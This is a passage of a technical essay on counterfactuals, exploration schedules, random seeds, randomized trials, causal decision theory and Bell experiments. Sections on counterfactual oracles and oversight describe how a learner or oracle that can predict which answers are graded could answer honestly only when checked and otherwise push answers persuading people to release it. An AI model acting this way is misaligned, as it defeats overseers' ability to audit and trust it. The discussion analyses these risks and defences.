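Even if the event has to happen, it may become rarer over time. *Density Zero Exploration*, which credits the idea to Garrabrant, looks for a schedule where the chance of exploring falls to zero but a trader who keeps making false bets still loses an unlimited amount of money.

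The chance of exploring can't fall too fast. If the agent explores on day n with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected number of explorations over all time is only one, and a rich enough trader can survive that many. With a probability of 1/n, the expected number is about 10 in the first 10,000 days and grows without limit. But a trader can then limit its false bets to days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The expected number of explorations on those days is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2.

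The solution is to explore enough on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. If today is the kth day in X, X contributes p(X)/k to today's chance of exploring. Suppose there were only two sets, all days and the powers of two, each with a weight of ½. The chance of exploring would be about 0.05% on day 1,023 and 4.6% on day 1,024.

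*Density Zero Exploration* shows that the total chance of exploring still falls to zero, because each set's contribution does. But the expected number of explorations within any infinite set X is at least p(X)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is infinite.

*A difficulty with density zero exploration* describes a problem that late results can cause for agents that rely on a trader to keep them exploring. The trader sells the statement "the agent explores", which pushes its price down. Until a result is known, the trader may owe money on each share it sold. If the price is 1/n and no results arrive between days 1,000 and 1,500, a trader selling one share a day collects about 41 cents and could owe $500. A trader that limits its possible debts sells too little to make unlimited profits from the shrinking exploration rate. The post now carries a note that the point is "still right, just not that relevant".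 Exploration still happens infinitely often if results come quickly on some infinite subset of the days.

Fading exploration delays irreversible mistakes but doesn't prevent them. Suppose again that one of ten actions is disastrous and the agent picks evenly among them when it explores. If it explores on day n with probability 1/n, its chance of surviving 10,000 days is about 37%, compared with 1 in 22,000 if it explores with a constant probability of 1%. But its chance of survival still approaches zero over time, because the unlimited exploration that ruins the dishonest trader also makes disaster certain.

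### Errors that shrink to nothing

Game theorists have a way to reason about events that never happen. Suppose an established firm threatens a ruinous price war if a rival enters its market. The rival stays out, so the threat costs the firm nothing. In 1975, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed that players should allow for a "trembling hand", a small chance that anyone makes any possible move by mistake. If the rival might enter by mistake, planning a price war has an expected cost, so the firm does better to plan on sharing the market. The rival can work this out, so it enters.

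Selten then lets the errors shrink to zero. An equilibrium passes the test if each player's strategy is still a best response along some sequence of shrinking errors. David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) applies a similar test to beliefs. A player's beliefs in a situation that never arises must be the limit of beliefs from games where every move has some chance of happening.

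The result can depend on how the errors shrink. Imagine an agent that always takes the $5 and could take the $10 only by error. A harmless slip of its arm would get it $10, while an electrical fault would make it take the $10 and drop it, leaving it with nothing. If a slip has probability s and a fault has probability d, the expected payoff given that the agent takes the $10 is 10s/(s + d). As ε shrinks to zero:

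| Chance of a slip | Chance of a fault | What the $10 seems to pay |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | $10 |
| ε | ε | $5 |
| ε² | ε | $0 |

In all three rows, the agent always takes the $5 in the limit. If the errors really happened, someone could estimate the relative rates of slips and faults by counting them, but when the errors exist only in a mathematical limit, the modeller has to choose those rates.

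It also matters whether errors happen together. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed imagining that each copy of the agent in Newcomb's problem has some chance of being replaced by a random program, and letting that chance shrink to zero. The reply was that this works if the copies are always replaced together, but that this assumption is too strong.

Suppose an agent always two-boxes except by error, and let c be the chance that the predictor's copy one-boxes by error when the agent does. One-boxing then seems to be worth $1,000,000 × c, and two-boxing $1,000. If the errors always happen together, c is 1 and one-boxing looks far better, but if they are independent, c shrinks to zero and one-boxing looks worthless.

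Garrabrant gives a similar example with proofs. An agent and its identical twin each take $5 or $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent ignores any proof about its own action, because there is always a tiny chance that it will do something else. But it accepts proofs about its twin, and Löb's theorem can yield a proof that the twin takes the $5, which makes taking the $10 look worthless. The commenter answered that the twin has the same tiny chance of doing something else, so no such proof exists. That rules out the proof, but if both usually take the $5 and their errors are independent, either one still gets nothing by taking the $10 in error.

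The AI researcher Jessica Taylor used shrinking errors to repair evidential decision theory. Taylor's agents consult a conditional oracle, an idealised device that compares how likely a program is to succeed given one action and given another. Its answers must be correct even about programs that consult it, and must be the limit of a sequence in which every possible set of answers has some chance of occurring.

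At every point in that sequence, an agent facing the 5-and-10 problem sometimes takes the $10 and gets more money when it does. The device therefore favours the $10, and in the limit the agent always takes it. Taylor proved that such devices exist for any finite collection of programs that always halt.

Taylor later found a three-option problem in which two agents can get stuck with a payoff of ½ when they could get 1. The first agent can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which chooses between ½ and 1. The second may choose ½ because it expects the first to end the game if it chooses 1. The first agent never ends the game in the limit, but along the sequence it may do so more often when the second chooses 1. A threat that is never carried out in the limit can therefore keep both agents from the best result, even though Selten's method was meant to remove such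 threats.

### Designs that assume instead of observing

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) designs a counterfactual oracle that never hides an answer. The oracle learns from the real world but chooses its answers using a separate model, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts what happens in that world, then shows it to real people.

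The oracle still has to predict how people respond to a blank screen, and Holtman acknowledges that its records contain no blank screens. The random erasures in the original design would supply them. Holtman suggests instead using occasions when people received an answer to a different question that told them nothing about the current one. This assumes that an irrelevant answer affects people the same way as a blank screen. The assumption fails if investors take a missing forecast as bad news, and the records would not show that it had failed. Holtman's approach also requires irrelevant answers, which may be hard to find if the oracle regularly forecasts similar companies.

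The theory of bounded rationality by Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer keeps the test but drops the randomness. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation:** in the long run, the agent's own estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- **Coverage:** if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent has to test it by taking the recommended option. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards grows without limit.

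One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the option, pays what it promised and receives the actual reward. Suppose taking the $5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the $10 gives a reward of 1. A hypothesis that promises 1 for taking the $5 loses 0.5 every time it wins, and soon can bid only from a small allowance. A hypothesis that promises 1 for taking the $10 breaks even and can keep bidding.

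This avoids the false-bet problem because a pessimistic claim can't block a test. Even if one hypothesis predicts that the $10 pays nothing, another can still promise 1 and win the auction.

The theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent doesn't take. In one example, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of ½ or an option that gives 1 only if the agent's program chooses the ½, so the second option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it. Regret, a common standard in learning theory, compares the agent's rewards with what other options would have given. An agent that always takes the ½ has a regret of ½ each time, because the other option would have given 1. An agent with a source of independent random noise can keep its regret low, but Oesterheld et al. find it implausible to require low regret, partly because minimising regret can mean minimising the rewards the agent actually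 gets. Their agent learns to take the ½ almost every time.

The agent still has to take an option to learn about it, so the event does happen, but no coin flip determines when. The theory also requires repeated decisions, representative tests, and at least one hypothesis under consideration that accurately promises a high reward. An example about betting on distant digits of π assumes that the choice of test rounds is unrelated to the digits because the agent can't predict them, so the difficulty of the arithmetic replaces the coin flip as the source of independence. The theory assigns no reward to an option the agent didn't take, so it can't be used to determine what that option would have yielded in a particular round.

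Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* instead treats beliefs about untaken actions as subjective. As in probability theory, the rules determine which sets of beliefs are coherent but not which beliefs to start with. In the most permissive version, the main rule is that a belief about an action's consequences must match what happens if the agent takes it. This version has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent tries an action only when it looks best, counting the value of the information it would bring, much as *Musings on Exploration* recommends.

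Demski rejects the permissive version, using a form of Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 only if a perfect predictor expects one-boxing. Suppose the agent believes that its choice can't affect what is in the big box. It one-boxes once as an experiment, gets $10, and concludes that two-boxing would have paid $11. A trader who correctly bet that two-boxing would pay $1 loses money, because the market settles the bet based on the agent's belief rather than an observation. The mistaken belief can apparently last forever. Under an ordinary conditional bet, the trader would have got the money back.

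Demski also argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The proposed remedy is to make the two converge as the agent learns, while letting them differ within hypothetical reasoning. Letting them differ there would block the proof that stops an agent from crossing the troll's bridge. Demski had not worked out a construction that does this, and thought a version based on conditional bets would probably still need the chicken rule.

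Coherence can rule out some combinations of beliefs, but it doesn't determine what a particular untried action would do. Demski suggests that people could supply some of the missing feedback by correcting an agent's beliefs about untaken actions when they seem badly wrong. This could keep the agent from trying something disastrous. But if nobody has ever tried the action, the correction is also a judgement, and it may be wrong for the same reasons as the agent's belief.

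## Is the random seed just another fixed fact?

A computer usually calculates its random draws, so a sceptic can object that injecting randomness only gives the program one more fixed input. Write

output = f(x, G(s)),

where f is the program, x is its input, G is the generator and s is the seed. Suppose the newspaper's forecaster prints 90% one time in a hundred and 10% otherwise. Its very simple generator multiplies the seed by 37, adds 11 and keeps the last two digits. If those digits are 00, the program prints 90%. With a seed of 42, the sum is 37 × 42 + 11 = 1,565, so G(s) is 65 and the program prints 10%.

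What would have happened if the predictor had printed 90%? Anyone who knows f, x, G and s can repeat the calculation and get 10%. The statement f(x, G(42)) = 90% is false in the same way as 7 + 5 = 13, and adding the generator only makes the calculation longer. The same objection applies to the exploring agents and the sampled language models. Each is a larger deterministic program that contains a generator, so its policy is still fixed.

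### A different seed

One reply is that the supposition no longer requires false arithmetic, because the program could have printed 90% with a different seed. A seed of 97 gives 3,600, which ends in 00, so the same program with the same input prints 90%. If the seed comes from the hundredths of a second on a clock, "had it printed 90%" can mean "had the editor started it 0.55 seconds later", which didn't happen but involves no contradiction. A hardware device that counts radioactive decays could also have given a different number. Without a seed, f(x) = 90% is false, and no outside event would make it true.

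The sceptic can answer that x could have been different too. If the bank's accounts had looked worse, the forecaster might have printed 90% without any generator. But then the bank would have been in a different state, and the chance of a run would have changed for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The seed is better than x only if nothing except the answer depends on it. So the first reply needs the seed to be independent, as well as able to have been different.

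The answer also depends on where the seed comes from. If the programmer writes 42 into the code, the seed is part of f, and the program can only print 10% on this input. We can imagine the programmer typing 97 instead, but we could just as easily imagine them writing a different program.

A coin defined by mathematics is even worse. Suppose the forecaster prints 90% if the two digits of π that start at the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place are 00. Nobody knows those digits, so odds of 99 to 1 against 00 would be fair. But the digits follow from the definition of π, and starting the program later wouldn't change them. If they are 37, "had they been 00" is another impossible supposition.

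### Learning from a fixed list

The other reply is that we can learn from a draw even if it couldn't have come out differently. In the British Medical Research Council's trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random sampling numbers to decide which patients received the drug. Sealed envelopes kept the allocations from the doctors until each patient had joined the trial. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. This result is no weaker because the allocation was fixed in advance, and Hill could have used the digits of π just as well.

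What has to hold is a relation between two lists. For each case i, let Tᵢ be 1 if G(s) assigns answer a and 0 otherwise, and let Yᵢ(a) be what would follow from that answer. If q is the share of cases assigned a, then

average of Y(a) in the cases assigned a − average of Y(a) in all cases = Cov(T, Y(a)) / q.

Cov is the covariance, meaning the average of the products minus the product of the averages. The equation is exact for any two lists of numbers, however they arose. The trial gives an accurate answer if the covariance is close to zero.

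Dividing by q makes estimates for rare answers sensitive to small correlations between the draw and the outcome. If q is 1% and the outcome follows half the time, a correlation of 0.02 shifts the estimate by 10 percentage points. In 10,000 cases, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.01, which gives the 5-point standard error calculated earlier for such an experiment. Adding more cases reduces the correlation due to chance, but not a systematic one.

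There are several ways to get a systematic correlation from a faulty design:

- The seed reflects something that affects the outcome, such as the number of withdrawals the bank reported overnight.
- People learn the draw as well as the answer, and react to both.
- One generator drives both sides of the experiment. A researcher who starts an agent and its simulated world from the same seed may find that the agent explores only when the world happens to be in a particular state. (Rival oracles, by contrast, benefit from sharing a draw.)

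A designer can check for these faults, but it is harder to rule out someone foreseeing the draw and acting on it. A doctor who could read the next envelope might hold back a frail patient until the treatment the doctor preferred came up. The sequence of allocations would be unchanged, but it would no longer be independent of the patients' health.

### Unpredictable to whom?

This is why Christiano's guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* needs a draw that the learner can't predict. Suppose a system grades 1% of answers and the learner gives 500 bad ones. The chance that all 500 escape grading is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, if the learner can't predict the draw, but all of them may escape if it can.

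Making the draw after the learner has answered stops the result from leaking to the learner, but a learner that has the seed can still calculate the result in advance.

The difficulty of that calculation depends on the generator and on who is doing it. With the newspaper's simple generator, one draw reveals all the later ones, because 65 always leads to 16. A generator seeded from a clock that counts microseconds is only slightly harder to predict, since someone who knows the start time to within a second has a million seeds to try. A good cryptographic generator with a secret 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. A faster method might exist, because the security of these generators rests on unproved assumptions about which calculations are hard.

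A computer with unlimited processing power could try every seed, keep the one that matched the draws so far, and use it to compute the rest. It would give each future draw a probability of 0 or 1, while we would give it 1%. Neither is a mistake, because the difference comes from what each of us can work out. The same is true of the self-referential sentence that some agents use to decide when to explore.

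Even physical chance may depend on the observer in this way. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* imagines that quantum events look random but follow a deeper theory that predicts them exactly. A strategy that seemed best to an agent who knew only quantum theory might then look suicidal to one who knew the deeper theory.

| Source of the draw | Could it have come out differently? | Who can predict it? |
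|---|---|---|
| Radioactive decay | Yes, if quantum chance is fundamental | Nobody, on the same assumption |
| Clock reading | Yes, if the program had started later | Anyone who can guess the starting time closely |
| Seed written into the code | Only if the code had been different | Anyone who can read the code |
| Distant digits of π | No | Nobody with present methods |

For an experiment on a capable learner, distant digits of π are a safer seed than a clock reading because they are impossible to guess in practice. A clock reading is easy to guess, even though it could easily have been different and the digits of π could not.

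The arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke have in mind might predict erasures, which is a serious concern. If it knows that no erasure is coming, every answer earns zero reward, so it has no reason to be accurate, and the reward does nothing to discourage an answer that persuades people to release it. It could correctly forecast a profit of 6 for company 20 whenever it foresaw an erasure and say anything the rest of the time, and its scored answers would still look perfect.

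An oracle that is merely fairly sure still has some incentive to be honest. Suppose a distorted answer would cost it L in lost score if an erasure happened, and would be worth t to it if people read the answer. Honesty is better if

εL > (1 − ε)t,

where ε is the probability that the oracle gives to an erasure. At 1%, L has to be more than 99 times t. At one in a million, it has to be more than 999,999 times t. If the oracle wants nothing except its reward for this question, t is zero and any positive ε is enough.

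Operators can make the draws much harder to predict by taking each one from a physical device after the oracle has answered. This is probably more than is necessary for current training data, but it is an easy precaution against an oracle that could otherwise predict the draws.

### What else would have been different?

A trial gives averages over many cases. For a single morning, we also have to ask what else would have changed if the seed had been different. Suppose the editor would have started the program 0.55 seconds later only if distracted by a report of queues outside the bank. Then if the forecast had been 90%, the news would also have been worse, and both would have made a run more likely.

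In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) calls this kind of reasoning back-tracking. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still angry. If Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so perhaps if he asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis accepts that the second reading can be correct in some conversations, but ordinarily we keep the past as it was and ask what would follow.

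Determinism makes it harder to suppose a different seed while keeping the past as it was. Lewis calls laws deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them perfectly are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. So if our laws are deterministic, any world that obeys them perfectly but where the clock gave a seed of 97 differs from ours at every past moment, though perhaps only slightly.

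Lewis discusses a recipe that avoids this by allowing a small exception to the laws:

1. Keep the past exactly as it was until shortly before the supposed event.
2. Allow a brief transition, with no more changes than the event needs.
3. After that, let everything develop according to the actual laws.

Philosophers call the exception a "small miracle". It could be a single neuron firing when it actually didn't. The transition has to take some time, because otherwise a match lying a foot from the matchbox would have to cross the gap instantly to be struck. Lewis thinks the recipe works for many ordinary suppositions but is not a complete theory. For example, it can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about a particular time.

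In the newspaper's case, a small miracle delays the editor's finger by about half a second. The bank and its customers stay as they were, the program prints 90%, and readers react, which gives us the single-case answer we wanted.

The recipe also works for a program with no seed, but then the miracle has to happen inside the computer, perhaps as a flipped bit. The machine prints 90% because it malfunctions, though the program's correct output is still 10%. With a clock seed, the miracle happens before the program starts, and the program runs correctly. With the π coin, no miracle can change the digits of π, so the machine has to malfunction again.

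A different seed may also change more than one answer. The newspaper's generator gives 65, 16 and 03 when it starts from 42, and 00, 11 and 18 when it starts from 97. If the newspaper uses one sequence all week, supposing it printed 90% on Monday also changes the draws for Tuesday and Wednesday. Using a separate seed for each day avoids this.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, uses a lottery to show why the separation matters. You decline to buy ticket 17, and 17 wins in a draw that could have gone otherwise. It seems true that 17 would still have won if you had bought the ticket. But it seems false that 17 would still have won if the company had used a different machine of exactly the same kind. According to Kment, this is because your purchase has no causal connection to the draw, while the choice of machine is part of the draw's history. On this view, Tuesday's draw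 stays the same if it has its own seed, but not if it comes from a sequence that Monday's seed started.

### When the past and the laws fix the choice

Causal decision theory's advice depends on what untaken actions would have caused, so determinism can affect it. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that shows the problem. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is the claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now takes Bet 2.

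| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie is sure determinism is true. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. But nothing she does now affects what happened in 10 million BC. If she gives P probability p, the causal expected value is 11p − 1 dollars for Bet 1 and 11p − 10 dollars for Bet 2. Bet 1 comes out $9 ahead whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends a bet she is certain to lose. Ahmed concludes that the theory is false.

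Changing how the theory handles suppositions doesn't rescue it, according to Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Elga considers every theory that values an action by its expected result on the supposition that you take it. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that you think is probably true. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You face two separate choices:

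- **Betting on the laws.** Raising your hand endorses D, and keeping it down denies D. You care only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods, so you should raise it.
- **Newcomb on the past.** You gain a large amount M if H is true, and a small amount T if you keep your hand down. You can't affect H, so causal reasoning recommends keeping it down.

No theory of this kind can give both answers. Let a be the probability that D and H are both true, supposing you raise your hand. Let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, supposing you keep it down.

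1. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true as well. So endorsing D is correct with probability a.
2. Denying D is correct with a probability of at least d. Raising your hand in the first choice therefore requires a to be greater than d.
3. If you keep your hand down and D is true, H must be false. So H is true with probability exactly d if you keep your hand down, and at least a if you raise it.
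4. To keep your hand down in the second choice however small T is compared with M, you need H to be at least as likely as if you raised it. So d can't be less than a, which contradicts step 2.

The trouble arises because we want to hold fixed whatever we can't control. *Decision-making under determinism* explains that we control neither the past nor the laws, which together determine what we do. So we can't hold both fixed and suppose that we do something else. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has tried to show that a different choice needn't change either the laws or the initial conditions, but *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* questions his argument.

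In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory by pointing out that people's beliefs change as they deliberate. As you lean towards an action, you become more confident that the past and the laws led to it. Fusco illustrates this with an accurate predictor who leaves $10 in Hoboken if she expects you to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expects you to go there. If you start out 75% sure that she expects you to stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. In one standard model of deliberation, you then lean further towards staying, until you are sure that you will stay.

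In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and you can collect another $5 only by going. Starting from the same beliefs, you go, since going gains you $5 whatever she predicted. Your final beliefs differ between the two problems. Fusco argues that Elga's proof rules out making both choices with the same final beliefs, but not starting from the same beliefs.

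This seems a good answer to Elga's proof, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's bet. Bet 1 looks better by $9 at every value of p, so no change in Suzie's beliefs will alter the recommendation.

Kment changes the theory instead. On Kment's version, you hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, and assess each action on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If you are sure that those facts determine your choice, the theory amounts to evidential decision theory, and Suzie takes Bet 2. If you are sure that they don't, it amounts to causal decision theory. If you are unsure, you take a weighted average of the two.

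The average can be very lopsided. In Kment's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is 99% reliable. Evidential reasoning values one box at $990,000 and both boxes at $11,000, while causal reasoning favours both boxes by $1,000. If determinism has a weight of w for both options, one-boxing comes out ahead by

979,000w − 1,000(1 − w).

Even at a weight of 1%, the lead is $8,800. Under Kment's theory, the source of an agent's random draw therefore matters. An agent whose choice depends on a pseudorandom draw should reason evidentially if it is sure that earlier facts fixed the seed, but one that uses a truly chancy device may have to reason causally. A trial could record the same averages with either source.

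Another response, which Fusco attributes to the philosopher James Joyce, is that if D is true, a problem like Suzie's isn't really a decision, because one of the options is impossible and the agent doesn't know which.

These disagreements hardly matter for the bank-run question. Whether we suppose a small miracle this morning or microscopic differences throughout history, the bank and its customers are practically the same. Readers react to the number in the newspaper and know nothing about the state of the world in 10 million BC, so printing 90% has practically the same effect either way.

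### Random settings in Bell experiments

A few physicists deny that random draws are independent of what an experiment measures, at least in quantum physics. The dispute concerns Bell experiments, in which experimenters send pairs of particles to two distant stations. Each station randomly picks one of two properties to measure, and every result is +1 or −1.

Suppose each pair carries fixed answers to all four possible measurements, A and A′ at one station and B and B′ at the other. Then

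AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

One of the brackets on the right is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2 for every pair, and its average can't exceed 2. The experimenters can observe only one of the four products for each pair, just as a trial can observe only one potential outcome for each patient, so they estimate each product's average from the pairs whose settings happened to select that product. This is valid only if the settings are independent of the answers the pairs carry.

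Quantum theory predicts totals up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have repeatedly found totals above 2. Most physicists conclude either that the particles carry no such fixed answers or that something influences them faster than light.

Superdeterminists reject independence instead. They argue that if the world is deterministic, the settings and the particles both follow from the same early state of the universe, and nothing guarantees that the two are unrelated. Giving up independence lets them keep determinism without faster-than-light influences.

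For example, suppose every answer is +1, except that B′ is sometimes −1 when the stations are about to measure A′ and B′. If B′ were −1 in all of those runs, the total would be 4. For the total to be 2.83, B′ must be −1 in about 41% of them.

The usual reply is that experimenters can choose the settings in almost any way. One team used the colour of light that had left distant quasars more than 7 billion years earlier, and another used the choices of about 100,000 volunteers playing an online game. The totals still exceeded 2. If correlations between the particles and the settings explained this, the particles would have to be correlated with both the quasars and the volunteers, each time by just the amount needed to match quantum theory's predictions.

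In 1976, the physicists Abner Shimony, Michael Horne and John Clauser objected that the same argument could be used to dismiss the result of any randomised experiment. A tobacco company could agree that the animals exposed to smoke developed more tumours, but insist that the random draw had picked the ones that would have developed tumours anyway.

Superdeterminists answer that the correlation might appear only in quantum measurements and not in ordinary trials. This is possible, but determinism alone doesn't support it. Hill's allocations were also fixed in advance, and that gave nobody a reason to think they were correlated with the patients' chances of survival. A superdeterminist needs a theory that predicts when the draws and the outcomes will be related, and nobody has produced one that most physicists find convincing.

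Researchers also use Bell experiments to generate numbers that nobody could have predicted, provided that nothing can travel faster than light. The method needs initial random numbers to choose the settings, so the guarantee that its output is unpredictable depends on those numbers being independent of the particles.
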